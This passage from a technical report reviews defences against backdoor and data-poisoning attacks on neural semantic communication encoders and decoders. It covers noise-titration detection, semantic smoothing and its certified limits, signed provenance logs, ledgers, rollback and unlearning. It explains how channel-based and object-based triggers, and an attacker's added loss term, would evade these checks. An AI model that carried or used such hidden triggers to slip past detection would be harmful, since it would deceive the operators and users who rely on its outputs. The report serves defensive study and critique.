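Wan and colleagues argue that trigger reconstruction, activation clustering and pruning followed by fine-tuning would all fail against CT-BA. They argue the same for STRIP, which blends each input with other images to see whether the output stays suspiciously constant, and Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that influence a decision. They did not run any of the five methods. Their argument is convincing for the methods that examine the input image, because CT-BA leaves it unchanged.

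It is less convincing for pruning. Wan and colleagues say that the neurons behind the backdoor also help the system cope with noise and fading, so removing them would harm honest users. That is plausible for a trigger based on fading. But at −15 dB, the noise level in their main tests, the system can recover hardly anything from an honest picture, so removing neurons that are active only on such a channel might not harm honest users. The attack survived the removal of up to 40% of the weights, but that test removed the smallest weights to compress the model and did not target neurons that are idle on good channels.

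Wan and colleagues propose a detection method called noise titration. The tester disconnects the encoder and feeds the decoder random noise of strength $r$. A separate classifier then examines each output and reports how confident it is about what the picture shows. The tester counts the share of $N$ outputs for which that confidence passes a threshold $\chi$:

$$\pi_r=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\max \Omega\big(g(r\delta_i)\big)>\chi\big]$$

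Here $g$ is the decoder, $\delta_i$ is a random noise sample, $\Omega$ gives the classifier's probabilities, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition is true. A clean decoder turns noise into a shapeless image, so $\pi_r$ should stay low. Once the noise is strong enough, a backdoored decoder produces a clear picture of the attacker's target, and $\pi_r$ rises towards 1. Wan and colleagues chose $\chi=0.8$.

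The test suits buyers because it needs only the decoder and a classifier. It may miss targets that the classifier was not trained to recognise, such as a particular medical scan. Comparing the outputs with each other could catch these targets, since a decoder that turns many different noise samples into the same detailed picture is suspicious whatever the picture shows.

Noise titration would probably also miss fading triggers. In another experiment by Wan and colleagues, apparently on a model with a fading trigger, the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time at every noise level on a channel without fading. To find such a trigger, a tester would have to send real encoded pictures through several types of simulated fading.

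Wan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could hide the decoder's reaction to noise by adding a term to the training loss. They also note that titration detects a backdoor but does not remove it. A buyer who gets a positive result can reject the model, but an operator who depends on it still needs to repair it.

### During use: cleaning or smoothing each picture

An operator who cannot inspect the training data or the model can still process each picture before sending it. *SemPurify* (2026) describes a method that restores pictures to disrupt possible triggers, without access to the receiving model. Earlier methods could alter details that later tasks need, so this one guides the restoration with information about the picture's content at several levels. The tests included image-to-image generators, which resemble semantic decoders more than classifiers do.

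Preserving the content is the right aim when the trigger is a faint pattern or a white square. It would not help against *CSBA*, where the trigger is a real object in the scene, because even a perfect restoration would keep the object, and the decoder would then erase it.

Yang and colleagues propose a simpler treatment alongside SemBugger, called semantic smoothing. It adds random noise to the picture before encoding and averages the reconstructed outputs over many noisy copies:

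$$S(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\epsilon)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the whole communication system and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The experiments used $\sigma=0.25$ for pixel values between 0 and 1, so a typical change is about 64 of 255 grey levels. This noise masks a faint trigger. The rest of the image survives because it is much stronger than the trigger and because averaging cancels most of the noise.

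Across five architectures and four datasets, the defence reduced SemBugger's success rate from above 99.9% to at most 0.89% on the good channel (25 dB), and from at least 94% to at most 0.97% on the poor one (5 dB). PSNR on clean images was 0.16 to 0.49 dB below that of an unattacked system. Accuracy on MNIST digits fell by 0.12 to 0.22 percentage points.

The quality figures are harder to accept. SemBugger reduced the quality of clean images, and the noise added by the defence should not restore it. Yet in all forty comparisons, the defended system had a higher PSNR than the backdoored system without the defence. For standard JSCC on CIFAR-10 at 25 dB, for example, the unattacked system reached 31.15 dB, the backdoored one 29.05 dB and the defended one 30.94 dB. Averaging several transmissions would cancel some channel noise and could explain part of the gain. Alternatively, Yang and colleagues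 may have measured the defended quality on a model without the backdoor.

The small losses also suggest that the defence has to average many noisy copies. In the same JSCC example, it adds only about 0.00004 to the mean squared error, while the noise in a single copy has a mean square of 0.0625. If the system passed all the noise on to the output, averaging it down that far would take about 1,600 copies. If compression removed three-quarters of the noise, it would still take about 400.

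Each copy has to go through the encoder, the channel and the decoder. At one symbol for every four image values, four copies use as many symbols as the original image has values, so sending hundreds would defeat the purpose of semantic compression. Yang and colleagues report a processing time of only 0.94 to 2.16 milliseconds per picture and describe the defence as merely adding noise to the input, which suggests a single copy. A single copy would need far less transmission and processing, but its output would not be the average that the formula describes.

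### What the smoothing guarantee covers

Smoothing has one advantage over every detector above, which is a mathematical guarantee that holds however cleverly the attacker designs the trigger. Let $x$ be the clean picture and $x'$ the version with the trigger. Yang and colleagues prove that the attack fails on most noisy copies of $x'$ if

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2\le R,\qquad R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

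The left side is the length of the trigger, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. $p$ is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy of the clean picture produces an output unlike any of the attacker's targets. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ converts that probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. For $p=0.99$ it is 2.33, which gives

$$R=0.25\times 2.33\approx 0.58$$

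A trigger of length 0.58 spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 colour picture changes each value by $0.58/\sqrt{3072}\approx 0.0105$, or less than 3 grey levels out of 255. The table compares this limit with triggers from earlier in the report. IHTG is Zhou and colleagues' faint version of BASS.

| Trigger | Length | Within 0.58? |
|---|---|---|
| Every value of a 32 by 32 colour picture changed by 2 grey levels | 0.43 | Yes |
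| IHTG on MNIST, at most 2% per pixel | At most 0.56 | Yes |
| IHTG on CIFAR-10, at most 4% per value | At most 2.2 | Only if most changes are well below the limit |
| An object covering 1% of a 32 by 32 colour picture, with changes of half the brightness range | 2.8 | No |
| The nine-pixel plus sign from 2022, white on black | 3 | No |

The guarantee therefore covers some faint patterns but not the simplest visible mark. A higher $p$ raises its limit only slowly, to 0.77 at $p=0.999$. More noise raises the limit further but damages pictures without triggers. The noise could still disrupt triggers beyond the limit, but an attacker who expected smoothing could train the backdoor on noisy pictures and use a stronger pattern, which the guarantee would not cover.

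To be 99% confident that $p$ is at least 0.99, a tester needs 459 noisy copies without a single failure. The tester also needs the clean picture to start from and the attacker's target pictures to recognise a failure. An operator in the field has neither, so the certificate describes how the system performs in a test and cannot confirm that a particular picture is safe.

The proof assumes that a clean picture never counts as a successful attack, so the guarantee makes sense only with a corrected version of the success threshold discussed earlier. Even then, it ensures only that most outputs will not resemble the attacker's targets, and those outputs may still be incorrect.

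A second theorem applies to the picture itself and limits the change in any output pixel to $\sqrt{2/(\pi\sigma^2)}$ times the length of the trigger, or 3.2 times for $\sigma=0.25$. At a trigger length of 0.32, this limit reaches the full brightness range, so the theorem gives no protection against longer triggers. It guarantees that no pixel changes by more than 10% of the brightness range only if the trigger is shorter than about 0.03. Spread evenly over a small colour picture, a trigger of that length changes each colour value by less than a fifth of a grey level.

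Neither theorem covers triggers in the channel, because the proof treats $f$ as the same system before and after the attack. CT-BA leaves the sender's picture unchanged, so the trigger's length is zero and the condition $\lVert x'-x\rVert_2\le R$ appears to hold for any positive $R$. However, changing the channel from 15 dB to −15 dB makes $f$ a different function, which outputs the attacker's picture for almost any input. The $p$ that a tester measured on the good channel no longer applies, and on the bad channel it would be close to zero.

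The over-the-air waveform of Sagduyu and colleagues also enters after the encoder, so their trigger-aware training works on the received signal instead. Moving the smoothing noise to the receiver would not defend against CT-BA, because extra noise at the decoder activates its noise trigger.

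## Tracing data and models, and recovering from a compromise

No detector is certain to catch all poison, so an operator may discover a backdoor only months after deploying the model. The operator then needs to know where the bad data came from, which models learned from it and which agents run those models. They can find this out from provenance, a verifiable record of where data or a model came from and what happened to it, but only if somebody has kept the record from the start.

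### One recording, from sensor to deployed model

Suppose a vibration sensor on a factory motor makes a ten-second recording that later becomes training data for a shared encoder and decoder. The sensor's software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the recording changes. It then uses a private key to sign the hash, the time and the sensor's identity, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Each later step adds a signed entry that includes the hash from the previous step.

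| Step | What to log and sign | What a check catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Sensor identity, time, hash of the recording | An impostor; a change after capture | A false reading from the real sensor |
| Processing | Program version, settings, hashes before and after | An undocumented edit | A harmful edit with correct paperwork |
| Labelling | Label and reviewer | A later change of label | A wrong label from an authorised reviewer |
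| Dataset | Version number, hashes of all records | A later addition, removal or swap | Poison already present at signing |
| Training | Dataset version, code, settings, starting model | The wrong data or starting model | A malicious loss function in approved code |
| Release | Hashes of encoder, decoder and knowledge base; approver | A swapped or mismatched part | A backdoor learned in training |
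| Installation | Device, model version, time | An agent with an outdated model | A device that reports a false version |

A valid signature proves who sent the data and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is true. If an attacker takes over the sensor, or plays a hum beside the motor, the false recording gets a valid signature and passes every later check. The operator can still use the log afterwards to find everything else that came from the same sensor.

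In *AI Data Security* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2025), security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to keep an append-only log, in which nobody can alter or delete old entries, and to have each person sign the changes they make. A permanently cropped or resized picture should become a new entry. Before every training run, the operator should check the database's certificate and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database.

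The agencies describe two attacks, only one of which hashes can detect. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy expired domains, in some cases for as little as $60, and replace the pictures there. A hash stored with each address exposes the swap. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot, and could poison up to 6.5% of it this way, according to an analysis that the agencies cite. A hash doesn't expose this attack, because the official snapshot already contains the false text when it is hashed.

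Their advice on distinguishing poisoning from natural drift is less convincing. They suggest that slow changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones an attack, but the attacker in the water-plant experiments moved a sensor's readings in small steps. An operator who followed this advice could easily mistake that attack for wear.

### Signing a signal that arrives with noise

A semantic link complicates these checks because the server receives noisy features instead of the recording, so it has nothing to compare with the original hash. The sensor could keep recordings for a few months so that investigators can retrieve and check them. The transmitted features need a signature that tolerates ordinary noise, because an exact one would fail.

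Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Secure and Efficient Distributed Semantic Communication System*, designed such a signature and tested its detection rate in simulation:

1. The sender divides the encoded message into $I$ values and uses a secret key shared with the receiver to select $k$ of them at random.
2. It signs exact copies of the selected values and sends them over a separate error-free link, such as Wi-Fi.
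3. The receiver compares these copies with the noisy values it received, and rejects the message if a difference is too large to be noise.

The attacker must not learn the selection before the message arrives, or they could alter only the unselected values. If they alter $x$ values by more than the threshold, the probability of detection is

$$P=1-\binom{I-x}{k}\bigg/\binom{I}{k}$$

A text of 1,000 words becomes 8,000 symbols, or 16,000 values. If an attacker alters 1% of the values, checking about 300 of them gives a 95% chance of detecting the attack. The copies and the signature add about 333 numbers, or 4% of the number of symbols. This fits the published result of over 95% detection for at most 5% extra communication.

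That percentage understates the overhead because it counts a 32-bit number as one radio symbol. If the error-free link carried four bits per symbol, 333 numbers would need 2,664 symbols, a third of the length of the message. Sending the copies with fewer bits would reduce this. The overhead is also much higher for short messages. A small colour picture compressed to 256 symbols has only 512 values, so the receiver would have to check 230 of them to catch a 1% change with the same probability. The signature brings the total to 263 extra numbers for 256 symbols. A sender could sign many pictures together, but the receiver would have to wait longer for the check.

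The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend quantum-resistant signatures, which are larger. Zeng and colleagues allow 1,024 bits (128 bytes) for a signature, while the smallest signature in the US standard ML-DSA takes 2,420 bytes. Using it would raise the overhead for the 1,000-word text from about 4% to 11%, calculated the same way.

The test also leaves out false alarms. If ordinary noise pushed one value in 1,000 past the threshold, a check of 300 values would reject about 26% of honest messages. The signature cannot reveal a backdoored encoder, because the sender signs whatever the encoder produces.

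### Tags on knowledge entries

Knowledge bases need similar records for each fact. Zhang and colleagues describe designs that tag every update with its source, its time and whether somebody has verified it. The operator can then quarantine an update that conflicts with existing knowledge, or undo it later.

In the earlier factory example, the graph might contain a verified entry that valve A feeds tank 3. A contractor's laptop then submits an unverified entry that valve A feeds tank 2. Quarantine keeps the old entry in use until an engineer checks the pipe, but if somebody has moved the pipe, the old entry is false. Sending the levels of both tanks until the engineer has checked would be safer. Quarantine also doesn't stop a false entry on a subject the graph doesn't yet cover, because there is no existing entry for it to conflict with. An attacker could also submit hundreds of conflicting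 entries to delay genuine updates.

Authenticated synchronisation makes each device check who issued an update before installing it. This prevents an impostor from spreading a false entry, but a false entry that has been approved still spreads reliably. Guo and colleagues consider it unrealistic for any single agent to coordinate all the knowledge bases in a network, especially since agents join and leave. Adding a version number to each message would at least let a receiver notice that its copy differs from the sender's.

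Zhang and colleagues call these defences relatively underdeveloped and note that they have no standard benchmark. Many designs rely on trustworthy information about sources, which may be unavailable when several organisations share a knowledge base. The survey reports no measured overhead for tags or quarantine. The tags should be small, so the larger overhead is probably the engineer's time.

### Protecting model slices in transit

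Large models are often sent in slices, and an attacker might replace one in transit. Meng and colleagues recommend tying each request for a slice to a strong identity, such as a digital certificate or a hardware fingerprint. They also propose extra protection for the most sensitive slices, such as the gradients of a classifier's last layer, which can reveal the correct labels of the training data.

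That is a good reason to encrypt some slices more strongly, but every slice needs an integrity check, since a change in any layer could alter the output. The supplier could sign one list containing the model's version number and the hash of each slice. A device would then detect a forged slice and request only that slice again. Without the version number, an attacker could send an old slice with a valid signature. The list adds little data, as 100 slices with 32-byte hashes need about 3 kilobytes.

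### What a blockchain ledger adds

A blockchain is a log that several parties maintain jointly, so no single party can secretly rewrite it. Zeng and colleagues propose a system in which devices upload their trained parameters to a blockchain and download the average it computes. To limit traffic, the devices mostly retrain a small set of knowledge vectors. On average, they update about 110,000 of the model's two million parameters per round, 35% fewer than one earlier method and 88% fewer than another.

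Those savings come from the training method, and the experiments do not measure the ledger's delay, energy use or storage. If 100 devices each uploaded 110,000 32-bit numbers per round and kept a full copy of the ledger, each copy would grow by about 44 megabytes per round. *Semantic Communication Networks Empowered Artificial Intelligence of Things* (2024) warns that reaching agreement on a blockchain can be prohibitive for devices with little energy.

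Storing only hashes on the chain takes less space. *SlideChain* (2025) does this for descriptions of lecture slides and keeps the full descriptions elsewhere. Anyone can recompute a description's hash and compare it with the one on the chain. For the 100 devices, the hashes would take about 3 kilobytes per round. However, a hash cannot restore a lost file, so the operator still needs backups.

Neither design stops an authorised participant from adding poison. Zeng and colleagues assume that insiders may spy on others but follow the protocol. If an insider uploads a poisoned update, the ledger records it and the averaging step includes it. Meng and colleagues review a framework that tries to keep out false information by requiring enough nodes to sign each piece of information first. This helps against one dishonest node, but nodes that share a backdoored encoder could all sign the same false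 result.

A factory that trains its own model probably doesn't need a blockchain. It could keep a signed log and regularly give an outside auditor its latest hash, which would expose any later rewriting. A blockchain makes more sense when competing suppliers or hospitals share a model and none of them trusts another to keep the log.

### Finding the affected models and agents

Suppose investigators learn that an attacker has controlled the vibration sensor since 1 March. They use the records to trace the sensor's recordings since that date to every dataset that contains them, every model trained on those datasets and every device that installed one of those models. They also have to find later models that were built from an affected model, and any data that an affected model labelled or rebuilt.

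*Trustworthy Provenance for Big Data Science* (2025) describes a blockchain system suited to this kind of search. Nobody can delete a provenance record, and correcting one creates a new version and keeps the old one. The system is designed to keep derived data consistent with the status of its sources, so marking a recording as bad could warn everyone who used something made from it.

The investigators should also trace the decisions the model influenced, including diagnoses, because replacing the model does not correct them. If the model wrongly classified motor bearings as healthy, engineers need to inspect those motors. A hospital would need to have doctors reread the affected scans.

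### Returning to a clean version

The operator first has to stop the harm by switching to a conventional link or returning to an older model. When returning to an older model, the operator has to restore the encoder, decoder and knowledge base together so that they still match. Some devices will be offline during the change, so receivers should reject messages with the wrong version number or keep both decoders for a while.

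The right version to restore is the last one saved before the poison entered, which may be much older than the version in use when the operator discovers the attack. Keeping old models takes little storage. A system with 53.5 million parameters, like the one in the two-transmitter experiment, takes about 214 megabytes, so two years of weekly copies would fill only 22 gigabytes. But an old model may perform badly in new conditions, so it is usually a temporary replacement while the operator retrains on clean data.

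Copies saved during a single training run are much less useful, because training normally shuffles the data and the poison appears almost immediately. If 1% of the images are poisoned and each batch contains 128, the chance that the first ten batches are all clean is about three in a million. An operator could instead train on the most trusted sources first and save a copy before adding each new source. If a source turned out to be poisoned, retraining could start from the copy saved before that source was added, although a model trained in this order might partly forget the earlier data.

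### Can an operator remove the influence of bad data?

Machine unlearning tries to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain examples, without retraining from scratch. For a simple average, this is easy. If 90 readings of 0 and ten false readings of 20 average 2, removing the false ones gives

$$\frac{100(2)-10(20)}{90}=0$$

This subtraction does not work for a neural network, because each training step starts from the parameters that the previous steps produced. The same difficulty arises in federated learning, even if the server has saved every update. In the earlier example, an attacker adds 0.005 to a parameter each round while honest participants move it back towards 0. After 100 rounds, the attacker has added 0.5 in total.

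| Honest pull per round | Parameter after 100 rounds | After subtracting the attacker's 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of its value | 0.056 | −0.444 |
| 0.1% of its value | 0.478 | −0.022 |

Subtraction makes the error eight times as large when the honest pull is strong, because honest participants had already corrected most of the damage. When the pull is weak, subtraction removes about 95% of the shift. A backdoor is probably closer to the weak case, but a real network has millions of interacting parameters and may not behave like this example.

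None of the experiments on semantic communication described earlier tests whether unlearning removes poison. The closest evidence is the fine-tuning test on street scenes, in which the stronger backdoors partly survived. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, but say this works only during training, not on a finished model. The language-model experiments give reason to doubt that dilution works against backdoors even during training.

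Unlearning also requires a complete list of the bad examples, and a detector may miss some. Retraining without any data from the compromised source takes more computation but is safer, because the operator doesn't have to identify each bad example.

Whichever method the operator chooses, they should test the resulting model. If investigators know the trigger and it fails in all 300 independent trials, they can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1%. This result doesn't apply to a different trigger from the same attacker, so the operator should also check accuracy by user, category and channel condition, and install the new model on a few agents before the rest.

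### Traceability and privacy in federated learning

Tracing a malicious update requires a record of who sent what, but that record can expose private data. Meng and colleagues explain that an attacker who sees a participant's gradients can sometimes reconstruct its training data, although this is harder with large batches and detailed images. A ledger that stores every update permanently would give attackers unlimited time to attempt the reconstruction.

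Secure aggregation avoids this risk but makes tracing harder. Suppose one participant's update is 0.1, another's is a harmful −5, and the two agree on a secret number, 7. The first adds it and sends 7.1, while the second subtracts it and sends −12. The server adds these and gets the correct total of −4.9, but the masked numbers don't reveal which participant sent the harmful update.

Each participant could also sign a hash of its real update combined with a random number. After an incident, investigators could ask for the update and check it against the hash. The random number prevents anyone from guessing a simple update by hashing every likely value. The server would also have to keep the masked messages, because otherwise a dishonest participant could sign the hash of a harmless update and send a different one.

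Another compromise between privacy and tracing is to hide updates only within small groups. Suppose 100 participants form ten random groups of equal size each round, and the server sees each group's total. If one attacker always makes its group's total look abnormal, each honest participant has a 1 in 11 chance of being in that group each round. After three rounds, on average fewer than 0.1 honest participants would have been in the abnormal group every time, so the attacker would usually be the only one. But the server also learns more about honest participants from small groups, and a group with unusual honest data, such as pictures of snow, could look abnormal too.

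Meng and colleagues also describe systems that inspect updates inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents the server's operator cannot read. One system filters out suspicious updates before combining the rest. Another randomly checks that participants followed the agreed training procedure, but a participant who follows it on poisoned pictures would still pass.

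Permanent records can also conflict with the need to delete personal data. The NSA, CISA and FBI accept that organisations may have to delete old material from an append-only database. A hospital could keep scans in ordinary storage, combine each one with a secret random number, and put only a hash of the result in the permanent log. Deleting a scan and its random number would leave a hash that reveals almost nothing, but investigators could no longer examine the scan.

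### What the EU AI Act requires

The security agencies' guidance is advice, but the EU AI Act will legally require high-risk systems to be protected against poisoning. Article 15, which activeMind.legal reproduces, requires, where appropriate, measures "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data and model poisoning, so the duty covers recovery as well as prevention.

The Act uses "model poisoning" for tampering with pre-trained components, such as a backdoored encoder that a manufacturer buys and trains further. A malicious update from a hospital in federated learning does not clearly fit that definition. Article 15 also includes a general requirement to resist "unauthorised third parties", but the hospital is an authorised participant, so whether the requirement covers its update could be disputed.

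The duty does not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, it starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The original date was 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Medical devices that use AI can fall into the later group, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' trade association, had wanted these devices to follow only the medical-device rules. Its *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that industrial AI won an exemption but medical devices did not. A decoder for hospital scans might therefore have to meet Article 15 in 2028, while a similar decoder in a factory machine might not.

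Manufacturers also lack the technical standards that would normally show them how to comply. A system that meets an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to satisfy the requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. A manufacturer preparing now must decide for itself which records to keep, how long to keep old models and how to test a repaired one.
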